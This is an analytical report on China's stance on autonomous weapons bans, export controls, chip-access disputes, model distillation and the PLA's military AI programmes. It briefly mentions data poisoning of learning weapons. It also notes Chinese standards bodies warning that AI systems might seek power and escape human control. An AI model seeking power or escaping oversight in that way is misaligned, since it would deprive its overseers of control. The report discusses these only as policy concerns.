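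If an enemy jammed the radio link, people could no longer suspend the munition at any time, so it would fail that condition for being acceptable. But it would not become unacceptable, because it would still attack only certain targets and its software would still be fixed. A weapon that many armies might want can therefore fit neither of China's two categories in the middle of a battle.

The proposed ban would cover the third weapon only if it killed indiscriminately. Suppose it is an armed underwater vehicle that attacks only warships and can tell them from ferries. It learns new tactics at sea that nobody predicted, and nobody can call it back. It has four of the five characteristics, but the ban would not apply because it doesn't kill indiscriminately. It wouldn't be acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it. The 2022 paper gives no rule for such a weapon.

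The comparison shows how much the choice of definition would matter if states agreed on a ban. It does not mean that US policy is stricter than China's, because the American definition is not a ban. China's own statements may also conflict. In September 2026, Fu Cong called for humans to make the final decision. If this applies to each attack, the loitering munition would break his rule, although it would be acceptable under the 2022 paper.

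### Would anyone build a weapon that meets the definition?

In 2020 Kania argued that the definition was so convoluted that it excluded the weapons most armed forces, including the PLA, were developing. She criticized the last three characteristics. No military seemed interested in a weapon that its own operators could never stop. A weapon that killed regardless of the target would already violate the laws of war. And if a weapon kept learning in battle, the enemy could manipulate what it learned, a danger similar to the data poisoning that CAICT described in 2019.

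Her second point is especially damaging because it affects how much the ban would add to existing law. International humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, with or without AI. If the new ban covers only indiscriminate weapons, it mostly repeats this rule, though it could still have some value because a specific treaty is harder to explain away than a general principle.

The PLA's usage is far from the diplomatic definition. In 2011 its official dictionary defined an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. A weapon that distinguishes its targets well is not indiscriminate, so China's proposed ban would not cover it. The dictionary entry predates most of today's technology, and Kania cautions that military thinking has changed since. Even so, she sees "daylight" between the diplomats' approach and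 the military's.

She also suggests a motive. PLA writers treat international law partly as a way to constrain an opponent, a practice they call legal warfare. By supporting a ban, China could put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose governments are more sensitive to public opinion, while keeping its own programmes. The narrow definition is consistent with this motive but does not prove it, because Chinese diplomats would have chosen a similar definition if they genuinely feared uncontrollable machines and saw no reason to give up controllable ones.

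Kania herself gives a reason to think the fear is real. The PLA values centralised command and is reluctant to give even its human officers much independence. As the armed wing of the Communist Party, it also has political reasons to distrust a weapon that might act unpredictably. China would therefore give up little by accepting a ban on weapons that nobody can stop, and would have good reason to observe it.

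In *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) also find a mixed position, with "many shades of grey" in how China understands the relation between people and machines in weapons, despite its repeated support for a legal ban. At the UN in October 2019, for example, the Chinese delegation called for a binding instrument on fully autonomous lethal weapons "to prevent automated killing by machines". That phrase would cover the loitering munition in the example, which would be allowed under the 2022 paper.

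### The case for starting narrow

Chinese diplomats don't accept that their definition is narrow. In interviews for an academic study excerpted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, Chinese delegates to the expert group said they expected rapid progress to soon produce weapons without any human oversight, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. If they are right, the ban would prohibit dangerous weapons before armies come to depend on them. But the delegates had an interest in defending their own proposal, and the study still concludes that the definition sets an "extremely high threshold".

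The blinding laser protocol shows how a narrow ban can work. It bans only lasers designed to blind people permanently, so armies can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. States could agree to it because they gave up so little. In the 2022 paper, China makes a related argument about autonomous weapons. It says that because much of the technology has civilian uses, a broader discussion brings in more concerns and disagreements and makes any result less likely. This is a serious point in a forum that decides by consensus, where a single government can stop a treaty.

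In the 2022 paper, China also argues that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defences and even their right to use the technology for peaceful purposes. It divides an attack into observation, orientation, decision and action, and argues that a machine can be autonomous at one of these stages without causing indiscriminate harm. For example, a reconnaissance drone might fly and search entirely by itself but carry no weapon. China therefore asks the group to distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones, and weapons aimed at equipment from those aimed at people.

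Other states gave examples that support this part of the argument. The Group of Governmental Experts' *Chair's summary of the discussion* (2018) describes an existing system for countering rockets, artillery shells and mortars, which is automated because it has to react quickly, though a human operator supervises it and can intervene. Delegations also heard about an underwater vessel under development that would compare sonar data with a register of ships to avoid torpedoing civilian ones. A ban on every weapon that selects and attacks a target without further human action might cover both, although the first protects people from attack and the second is meant to spare civilians.

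In April 2018, delegations had no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons for China to reject. They disagreed about whether such weapons already existed, whether a weapon had to be lethal to count, and whether a stop button mattered. Some suggested criteria almost as strict as China's, such as counting only systems that were under no human control after activation and outside the chain of command. According to the chair's summary, the group could leave lethality, the stop button and self-learning for later. These are three of China's five characteristics, so China was insisting on settling questions that others were ready to postpone.

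The argument for a narrow start would be stronger if China had proposed a second step. Under the 2022 paper, countries would choose their own measures for all the weapons outside the ban. They would train operators, restrain their own research and exchange experience through case studies and workshops. These are useful confidence-building measures, but they would not limit any weapon. Countries could agree to the narrow ban, which covers almost no weapons, and go no further.

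China could propose a broader ban and still allow defensive weapons. The ban could apply to lethal weapons with any one of the last three characteristics, instead of only those with all three. It would then cover lethal weapons that nobody can stop, that kill indiscriminately, or that learn beyond what people expect. Loitering munitions that can be recalled and systems that shoot down rockets would remain legal. The ban could also cover ordinary missiles that nobody can divert after launch, but the drafters could prevent this by keeping the requirement of autonomy.

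### Two more years of talks

China's position before the CCW's Seventh Review Conference was cautious. Its *Working paper* (2025), a statement to the convention's members that November, calls the CCW "the most appropriate forum" for discussing lethal autonomous weapons and asks for the expert group to make substantive progress as soon as possible. It also asks for a balance between legitimate military needs and humanitarian concerns. The paper cites the 2021 position paper and the 2022 paper on AI ethics as China's contributions, but it does not repeat the call for a ban or mention the five characteristics.

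The conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama sought a binding protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. Because the 128 member states decide by consensus, this opposition blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

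The members instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will decide whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after it is drafted. NPR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference, defended the result as a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules immediately.

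China's position on the treaty mandate is uncertain. It was not one of the seven states leading the campaign for a protocol. Jurist names only the United States and Russia among the major military powers that opposed the mandate, and its report includes no Chinese statement. Halfway through the conference, the activist group Stop Killer Robots published a count of supporters headlined *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. According to Jurist, the count also includes states that are merely open to negotiating one. China's earlier papers are consistent with being open to negotiations, but they do not establish that it was among the 98 or that it backed a binding instrument in November 2026.

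China let the compromise pass, though any member could have blocked it. The result is close to what China had asked for a year earlier, which was more work by the same experts in the same forum. The experts now have to agree on which weapons the instrument should cover. If they adopted China's five characteristics, China could accept a binding ban and probably keep every weapon it has. A ban based on the American definition would cover the recallable loitering munition. Chinese support for it would be much stronger evidence that China is willing to limit its own forces.

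## Why do the reports treat export controls and decoupling as part of the problem?

In its papers on military AI, China also makes a request that would not limit any weapon: it wants other countries to stop withholding technology. Chinese officials and scholars count export controls, the licences and bans that keep goods or know-how from foreign buyers, among the causes of the rivalry they warn about. They say the same of decoupling, the deliberate cutting of trade, technology and research ties between economies, here mainly China and the United States. Their argument has four premises:

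1. AI serves both civil and military ends.
2. Every state has a right to use technology for peaceful purposes.
3. Controls that governments justify by security hold back other countries' civil development.
4. The controls also deepen mistrust, so each side races harder.

If all four premises are true, lifting the controls would help prevent an arms race. The premises appeared separately in Chinese documents between 2018 and 2025, and the link from controls to an arms race is still the least developed.

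### From a weakness to a right

In 2018 CAICT treated dependence on foreign technology as a weakness that China should fix by making its own chips and basic software. It did not say that anyone else was obliged to supply them. The concern was topical because that April the US Commerce Department had barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and ZTE soon stopped most of its business.

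In the last paragraph of its December 2021 position paper on military AI, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs cites the technology's "dual-use nature". It asks countries to "remove man-made barriers" in science, stop "overstretching the notion of national security", and ensure everyone's right to peaceful uses. The ministry also mentions mistrust in the paper, but attributes it to the pursuit of military advantage rather than to trade barriers.

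The 2025 white paper uses harsher language. In it, China's State Council Information Office accuses "a handful of countries" of a "small yard with high fences" mentality, of cutting supply chains, and of restricting developing countries in the name of nonproliferation. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had used the yard-and-fence phrase to promise strict controls on only a few technologies. China complains that the controls have since expanded beyond those few.

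The office placed this passage in its opening chapter on threats to peace, near its charges about military build-ups and abandoned treaties, but it doesn't explain how a ban on selling chips would lead anyone to build more weapons. Cai and Wang (2025), both of Fudan University, come closer to an explanation. They argue that Washington has applied four traditional strategies of war (attrition, denial, punishment and risk) to its technology policy, with tools that include export controls, investment screening and technology alliances. A government that believes it is under this kind of attack has little reason to trust the attacker's proposals on arms control.

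Wang Jisi, one of China's best-known specialists on the United States, makes a more cautious connection in *The Coming Technology Picture* (2023). He expects worries about data security and general distrust to intensify "technological competition". That competition would become an arms race only if the armed forces on both sides turned it into weapons. This is plausible, given how much Chinese military writers worry about falling behind, but the official papers assume it without arguing for it.

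### The peaceful-use resolutions

In 2021 China took the claim about rights to the UN General Assembly, submitting a resolution on peaceful uses of technology. According to the State Council Information Office, the resolution stresses every state's "inalienable right" to take part in the fullest possible exchange of technology for peaceful purposes and calls for an end to undue restrictions on developing countries. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working Paper on UNGA Resolution "Promoting International Cooperation on Peaceful Uses"* (2024) describes the resolution's aim as advancing nonproliferation and peaceful uses together and strengthening the UN's role.

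The language comes from older treaties. The text published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) begins by recalling the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the convention against biological weapons. Under the nuclear treaty, most countries gave up nuclear weapons and accepted inspections of their nuclear materials, and in return the treaty recognised their right to nuclear energy. No country has renounced military AI or let inspectors check how its chips are used, so the comparison supports China's claim to the benefit without the obligations that came with it.

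The UN General Assembly first adopted *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* in 2021, with 78 votes in favour, 53 against and 32 abstentions, according to the UN record. Abstentions don't count towards the result, so the resolution passed comfortably, but fewer than half of the countries taking part supported it. The State Council Information Office calls this "broad support". The General Assembly adopted a second version on 7 December 2022 and a third on 2 December 2024, both by what the office describes as an overwhelming majority, though it gives no figures. The latest version passed in autumn 2026 and, like the others, is not binding.

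The resolution's sponsors give some indication of which countries share China's view. The 2021 draft had 27, including Russia, Pakistan, Cuba and Ethiopia. The 2024 draft had 28. Nigeria, Rwanda and Kyrgyzstan were among the new sponsors, while Algeria, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan had dropped out. China presents the resolution as a cause of the developing world, but India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa sponsored neither draft. They may still have voted for it.

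### China's own export controls

China has an extensive export control system of its own, and its government is proud of it. The State Council Information Office's white paper attacks other countries' export restrictions, but it also describes China's Export Control Law, which covers nuclear, biological, chemical, missile and other dual-use goods. New regulations and a single control list for dual-use items came into force in December 2024. The office also reports better enforcement and training for exporters and universities.

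This is not necessarily hypocritical, because the white paper opposes the "abuse" of controls and their use as a tool for decoupling, not all controls. Keeping missile parts from terrorists differs from holding back a rival's economy. But each government decides for itself what counts as abuse, and China's own controls on minerals are hard to distinguish from the kind the white paper opposes. In 2023 China began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need. In April 2025 it added seven rare earths, which are used in magnets, motors and many weapons.

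On 9 October 2025 the Chinese Commerce Ministry went much further, claiming authority over some foreign-made products that contain small amounts of Chinese rare earths and announcing a case-by-case review of exports meant for advanced chips or for research on AI with potential military uses. After Xi met President Trump in South Korea, the ministry suspended these measures for a year.

The October rules rest on the same reasoning as American chip controls, that a seller may refuse to supply dual-use material because the buyer may put it into military AI. China can answer that it was retaliating, which supports the premise that controls lead to more mistrust and more controls. But that answer does not fit well with an inalienable right to the fullest possible exchange, since foreign buyers of Chinese metals would have the same right.

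### Who loses from decoupling?

Peking University's Institute of International and Strategic Studies gave the frankest Chinese answer in a report it published on 30 January 2022 and took down a few days later. The eight-page report, whose title translates as *China-US Strategic Competition in Technology: Analysis and Prospects*, was a shortened version of an interim report. The journal *Science* downloaded it before it was removed and published an account of the episode, *A Beijing think tank offered a frank review of China’s technological weaknesses* (Normile, 2022). Wang Jisi, the institute's president, oversaw the study, and a doctoral student and two research assistants contributed.

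The team compared China and the United States in information technology, AI and aerospace, using scientific citations, patents, research spending and the movement of researchers. The short version did not include the supporting data. The team concluded that China trailed the United States in most fields, matched it in a few and led in very few. It wrote that both countries would lose from decoupling, "but China's losses may be greater at present". It gave no figure for those losses, and its measures are better suited to assessing scientific strength than the effects of a halt in trade.

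The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* quotes a bleaker passage, in which the researchers expected only industries with low technology or low added value to remain "linked". According to Asia Times, they also described an American plan for an alliance of "technology democracies" that would make it harder for China to buy key equipment and keep its talent.

China was already losing AI talent. The China Project's *Why did a Peking University paper on China’s tech deficiencies get deleted?* highlights the finding that 88% of the Chinese who had gone to the United States to study AI found work after graduating, while only 10% returned to China.

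In January 2023 Wang published an English essay on the same three fields, which gives more detail.

| Field | China's strengths | American strengths | Effect of decoupling so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology | A head start in 5G; makes every type of chip | Operating systems, design software, overall lead in chips | Severe: sanctions hurt Huawei and even disrupt firms not on the lists |
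| AI | Face and speech recognition, computer vision; level in number of papers | AI chips, original research, top talent, military uses | Partial: companies and scientists still work together |
| Aerospace | Beidou satellite navigation, civilian drones | Nearly everything else | Almost complete in space; Chinese airlines still depend on Western aircraft |

Wang saw only limited gaps between China and the United States in AI software and algorithms because so much of the code was open. The American advantage was in hardware, which export controls can restrict. He predicted "precision decoupling", in which Washington would hold on to the core technologies China could not replace and relax the rules for everything else.

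Nobody has explained publicly why the 2022 report disappeared. South China Morning Post's *US-China tech war* notes that the institute had posted all 7,600 characters on its official WeChat account and that Chinese media had shared them, so the report was widely seen. Denis Simon of Duke University told Normile that the reasons were probably political, because a leading university had described China as weak and vulnerable. The China Project suggests that the authors also asked whether China could find its own way in technology without the United States as a guide, a question at odds with national plans for self-reliance.

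Wang's essay makes the first explanation look a little too simple. It appeared on a Peking University website and repeats most of the weaknesses, but not the sentence about who would lose more. A Chinese professor could evidently publish an account of China's shortcomings, at least in English, a year after the report was taken down. That sentence was more awkward for diplomats, who say that decoupling harms everyone, because Washington could conclude from it that the policy hurts China most.

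Later work suggests that the losses are uneven. Han, Jiang and Mei, three economists, find that Chinese firms under American sanctions, and the companies that buy from them, become less profitable and innovate less. But firms further up the supply chain grow more productive and do more original research. This is mixed evidence for the Chinese argument, because the controls hold back development but also help build the domestic industry that CAICT wanted in 2018.

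In a paper that CSIS translated, other Chinese economists think American business interests and party politics will limit how far Washington can go. They advise Beijing to improve relations with America's allies, trade more with developing countries, stay open to talks and invest in science, none of which depends on persuading the United States that China has a right to American chips.

### The case for controlling chips

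American supporters of the controls usually defend them as a way to stay ahead. In *Winning the Defining Contest*, Williams (2025), then at the Center for Global Security Research in California, argues that the United States should use export controls and investment limits to preserve its lead while adopting AI throughout the economy and government "without undue regulation". Chinese officials who read this will see it as confirming their suspicion that the controls are meant to keep the United States ahead.

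A better argument is that chip controls can serve as arms control where no treaty exists. Companies train the most capable AI models on many thousands of advanced chips. Only a few firms can design and make these chips or build the machines that produce them, so a few governments can restrict the supply. Customs officers can count chips because they are physical objects, unlike software, and a government can refuse an export licence without Chinese consent or inspectors in Chinese bases. A chip rule also needs only a performance threshold, whereas diplomats in Geneva have failed for a decade to agree on a definition of an autonomous weapon.

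On this view, an army with less computing power develops new systems later, which gives governments more time to write rules. AI's dual use becomes a reason for controls, because if nobody can tell a civilian chip from a military one after the sale, the only workable limit is on the sale itself. China's own policy supports this argument, since the State Council told civilian and military users in its 2017 plan to share their AI technology.

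China accepts a precedent for export controls in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which it takes part. The group's members agree among themselves which nuclear goods to withhold, and countries that want to buy them have no veto. The State Council Information Office says that China helps revise the group's guidelines and control lists.

The precedent is weaker than it looks, though, because the suppliers' group supports a treaty that almost every country has joined, while chip controls support the policy of one country and its partners. Arms control also means agreed limits, but the United States restricts China's supply of chips without accepting any limit on its own, so "denial" would be a more accurate word. Denial might still reduce the danger, but only if the benefit of slowing military AI outweighs the harm of intensifying the rivalry.

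### What the controls had done by late 2026

The Biden administration introduced its first wave of chip controls in October 2022, and they have had a large effect on China's computing power. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, produces about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, based on the performance and number of chips each company makes. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up, because the controls restrict the main ways it could expand.

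The same gap appears between individual data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that a Huawei centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The chip shortage affects Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (quoted in Williams). Six months later his company released a model that competed with the best American ones. The gap between Chinese and American models is still far smaller than the gap in chips. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) says Chinese models may lag American ones by up to nine months and blames the export controls, the immaturity of Chinese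 chips and American action against copying.

Both sides agree that the controls have held back Chinese AI, but it is less clear that they have held back the PLA. A drone that recognises a warship needs far less computing power than a chatbot, and it can run on older chips. The controls probably have among the least effect on loitering munitions and swarms, the weapons that appear in most Chinese scenarios of accidental war. The controls should matter more for military uses that need the largest models, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software or sifting large amounts of intelligence.

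Chinese companies can get around the export controls by renting chips in other companies' data centres abroad. The Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November 2026, after what *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (CBS News, 2026) calls a scandal at the chipmaker. The rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). Supporters see the rule as closing a gap, but a Chinese diplomat would see it as expanding the controls again, this time to countries that are not party to the rivalry.

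The evidence on whether controls feed a race is also mixed. Cao (2026) reports in *How US export curbs are forcing China to redesign its AI chip* that Chinese technology companies are moving from general-purpose processors of the kind Nvidia sells to custom chips. The controls helped cause this shift, which speeds up the technology race. But by 2017, five years before the first wave of controls, China's leaders had already decided to build a home-grown AI industry and to put AI into national defence. The controls can't have caused those decisions, and at most removed doubts about them.

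### The dispute over distillation

Developers with fewer chips have more reason to learn from models that others have trained. One way to do this is distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a strong model's answers to a very large number of questions. TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems* explains that this weakens the controls because the strong model's owner has already paid for the expensive computing, and the copy can run on modest hardware.

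The dispute grew through 2026. In February, according to Lawfare, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had distilled their models. Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with its Claude model, made through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to Chinese laboratories. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo accusing groups based mostly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, American officials threatened investigations and sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce responded in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question about the United States*.

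That month a Reuters review of Chinese research papers, republished by MyJoyOnline, found that researchers linked to the PLA and other military institutions widely used distillation, some of it from leading American models. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, who had analysed more than 60 of the papers, thought the value lay in the reasoning behind an answer, which is much harder to teach a model than the answer itself. This is the strongest evidence against treating civilian AI as harmless trade, because the military researchers were using a commercial model open to ordinary customers. It also counts against relying on chip controls, since these researchers got what they wanted without the chips.

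On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on what the NSA called "Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies". MeriTalk reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) in millions of interactions since late 2024. According to CyberScoop, the agencies concluded from the scale that distillation was a critical part of China's industrial policy for AI. Scale alone doesn't establish that, because six companies short of chips could each have taken the same short cut without any order from the state.

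Two Chinese ministries replied the next day. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the Commerce Ministry's combative response. The ministry's spokesperson called distillation a neutral and common technique, and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson also said the accusation showed "double standards" and served an American "computing power monopoly". China would take countermeasures if the United States punished its companies, the spokesperson said, but was also willing to discuss the matter in the AI dialogue that the two presidents had agreed to hold.

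The Foreign Ministry was milder. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, had not read the reports in question, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). She credited Chinese progress to self-reliance and open cooperation. The timing explains some of the restraint, since the two countries' leaders planned to meet later that month, according to Reuters' *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (2026).

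The Commerce Ministry's reply does not quite address Washington's complaint. American companies distil models too, but the dispute is about doing it without permission, and the spokesperson did not mention false accounts or evading the limits that owners had set. Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to use, so an American company that distils one is in a different position from a company that hides its identity. The ministry has a better point about motive. A government that restricts chips, then rented access to them, and then the answers of models that run on them is trying to hold back a competitor as well as protect property. After the April memo, a research centre at Fudan University had similarly described the dispute as a new round of technology controls that reflected American unease about China's open models.

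The following week, on 14 September, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said in a statement separate from this exchange that spreading "threat narratives" about AI was in nobody's interest. According to Xinhua's report, which the PLA's website carried, a reporter had asked him about calls by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk for companies to slow down work on the most advanced AI, and about Amodei's view that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. Guo replied that such narratives, along with confrontation and "vicious competition", would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

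He did not comment on the slowdown itself. His government could have welcomed at least that part of the proposal, since Chinese standards bodies had already warned that AI systems might seek power and escape human control. But the reporter had tied the slowdown to the idea that China must not be ahead, and after four years of chip controls, a Chinese official takes an American request to slow down to mean that China should stay behind.

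## Does China's military build-up contradict the warnings?

In the November 2025 white paper, China's State Council Information Office promised that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". In the same sentence, it said that China is advancing its "military intelligence" and building modern armed forces. "Military intelligence" here evidently means the armed forces' use of AI, not spying. The government therefore saw no contradiction between the pledge and the build-up.

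The rest of the sentence lists the reasons for the build-up: worldwide trends in military technology, national security, the practical needs of defence, and the condition of China's own forces. This implies that a country arming to meet its own needs is not racing anyone. But other armies set the worldwide trends, and a government judges its security needs partly by what its rivals have. In an arms race, states build up in reaction to one another, so at least two of these reasons describe taking part in one.

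According to the white paper's chapter on defence policy, China will strike only after an attack and will never seek hegemony, so "a stronger Chinese military always adds strength to the world's peaceful forces". Anyone who accepts this stated purpose can't count a Chinese weapon as part of an arms race, however many China builds. Most governments believe something similar about their own forces. A security dilemma begins when their neighbours see the weapons but not the purpose.

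The office also says China will not race on nuclear weapons "in terms of level of expenditure, quantity, or scale", and that China spends a smaller share of its economy on defence than the United States does. By this standard, a country can keep improving its weapons without racing as long as it doesn't try to match its rival's numbers. AI is well suited to such improvements, because new software could let an existing drone find its own targets without adding aircraft to the fleet. The pledge on AI contains no measure of size or quality, so it would be very hard to show that China had broken it.

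### The speeches of October 2018

Xi Jinping ordered the build-up long before the office wrote the pledge. In autumn 2017 he told the party congress to "accelerate the development of military intelligentization", as Kania records. The PLA uses the term "intelligentized warfare" for warfare organised around AI, which it expects to follow warfare based on information technology.

A year later, on 24 October 2018, Major General Ding Xiangrong explained the aim to foreign visitors at the Xiangshan Forum in Beijing. Ding was deputy director of the general office of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, so he worked much closer to the decisions than the CAICT project team that had warned of an arms race the month before. According to CNAS, he wanted to use the new technology to "narrow the gap between the Chinese military and global advanced powers". He was describing a reaction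 to other armies.

The defence executive Zeng Yi, who called the growing military use of AI inevitable, spoke at the forum the next day. He compared today's weapons to the human hand and future AI systems to the brain. He said AI might "completely change the current command structure, which is dominated by humans" and put an "AI cluster" in charge. Three years later, Chinese diplomats were asking other states to keep weapons under human control. Zeng Yi had a commercial interest in selling weapons, but Allen, writing for CNAS, found his ideas consistent with wider military thinking. In 2016, a publication from the military commission's joint command centre had similarly concluded from AlphaGo's victory at Go that AI had great potential in combat command.

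The PLA was also hiring researchers. In early 2018 an institute under the National University of Defense Technology set up two centres in Beijing, one for unmanned systems and one for AI. Within a year each had more than 100 researchers. The AI centre worked on robotics, communication within drone swarms, wireless networks and cybersecurity, and Allen thought it probably did classified work too. He ranked the two centres among the largest and fastest-growing government AI research organisations in the world, though the Chinese company SenseTime had about 600 full-time researchers.

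### Drones for export

By 2020 China led the world in exports of medium-altitude, long-endurance drones, which can circle over an area for many hours. Kania attributes this to low prices and to Chinese companies' freedom to sell to armies that American firms could not or would not supply. A state-owned aerospace group had opened factories for its CH-4 drone in Pakistan, Myanmar and Saudi Arabia, and Beijing would find it much harder to withdraw these factories than to refuse a shipment.

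Most of these drones need a remote pilot. Ziyan's Blowfish A2 is closer to what Chinese diplomats warn about, because the company advertised it as capable of autonomous strikes. Customers could arm it with missiles or machine guns. Ziyan sold it to the United Arab Emirates and was reportedly negotiating with Saudi Arabia and Pakistan in November 2019.

The 2025 white paper lists three principles for arms exports. A sale must help the buyer defend itself legitimately, must not harm regional or world peace, and must not interfere in the buyer's internal affairs. China says it sells only to sovereign states and requires them to promise not to pass the weapons on without its consent. None of these rules concerns autonomy, so selling a government a drone that picks its own targets could satisfy all three principles. The promise not to pass weapons on helps keep them from terrorists, but it does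 not stop terrorists from recovering drones that crash.

### The programmes of 2025 and 2026

China's parade in September 2025 emphasized uncrewed machines. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* lists ground vehicles, air and sea drones, and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets. A parade is weak evidence of what such machines can do by themselves because, as Kania points out, a weapon's autonomy cannot be judged from its appearance. In 2020 she found no direct evidence that the PLA had fielded anything that fully met the PLA's own definition of an "AI weapon". In June 2026 experts told Euronews that the extent of China's military AI was still unclear (*'AI is the key to global power status'*, 2026).

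The PLA's invitations for companies to bid on work are more informative. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 AI-related invitations from 2023 and 2024 and focused on those about command, intelligence and targeting. In one, the PLA sought a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In others, it sought software to predict unrest abroad from news and social media, or to make and detect deepfakes.

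Many notices asked for ways to find American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. This is the clearest evidence that China is arming in reaction to the United States. But the PLA also wants AI to help commanders make decisions because it thinks its own officers are not good enough. This is a domestic reason, of the kind the white paper gives, and would remain even if the Pentagon cancelled all its AI programmes.

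Most of the projects were small and had to finish within three to six months, and none was for a major weapon. They are evidence that the army is experimenting, rather than that it has already equipped its troops. They don't include secret work, so the whole effort must be larger. *How Civilian Tech Is Powering China's Army to Rival the US*, an article from Army Recognition, summarises a companion study of 2,857 contracts that the PLA awarded in the same two years. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which only 338 won more than one.

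Some of the newest research concerns robots that could fight in cities. AsiaOne's *From dance floor to war* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 100 procurement notices, studies, patents and other records about humanoid robots. In August 2025, researchers from the National University of Defense Technology modelled an attack on an occupied building. In their model, six robots (humanoids, robot dogs or small vehicles) joined two assault teams and helped troops clear the building room by room. The researchers expected the equipment to be available in five to ten years, but did not specify the robots' weapons or how the robots would treat civilians. Reuters found no armed humanoid in any operational Chinese unit. The US Army has begun its own competition for military humanoids.

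Chinese military writers disagree about how much autonomy armed robots and drones should have. In July 2025, the PLA's newspaper discussed how robots might be authorised to fire on a living target once a human had verified it. On most readings, that would meet the government's demand for human control. But CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* summarises an article in The Diplomat about PLA-linked research into lethal drone swarms that would strike with minimal human oversight in urban combat, perhaps in Taiwan.

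On 30 July 2026 Xi told the Politburo to expand the military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually build an "intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026). Less than seven weeks later, his defence minister opened the Xiangshan Forum by calling for rules on AI.

### What has slowed the PLA down

Chinese experts are less impressed with their country's progress than the parade might suggest. CSET studied 58 journal articles on AI and future weapons, written between 2016 and 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics at leading universities. It identified three main obstacles:

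- The PLA had limited access to data for training its systems.
- Too few of its people had the necessary security clearances and technical knowledge.
- It lacked the advanced processors that large neural networks need.

In a follow-up study, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 articles from 2020 to 2022 and looked most closely at the 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA had written 20 of these, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry another 16. They worried about network security, communication during heavy fighting, poor sensors, and weak testing standards. Many also doubted that AI was trustworthy enough for war and feared that it would kill civilians or fire on friendly troops.

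Both studies measure opinion, which may not match the PLA's actual equipment. An academic may know nothing about a secret programme, and an officer who knows of a failure may not be free to describe it. Bresnick treated calls to improve a technology as a sign that it was lacking, because criticising the PLA openly can damage a career. This approach is reasonable but could make the PLA look weaker than it is. The articles also predate the recent progress of Chinese language models. The long list of civilian suppliers suggests that the PLA has been looking for outside help with its shortage of skills.

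Other limits may last longer. Cheung (2025) testified to a US congressional commission that the PLA's centralised command might slow any move to fully autonomous warfare. He also noted that Chinese robot makers depended on foreign processors and high-end actuators, the parts that move a robot's joints.

None of these obstacles is a form of restraint, since an army trying to get the data or chips it lacks has not decided to hold back. The doubts about trustworthiness are more relevant, because they could lead officers to field fewer weapons, or field them later, even without an agreement.

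### Four readings of the warnings

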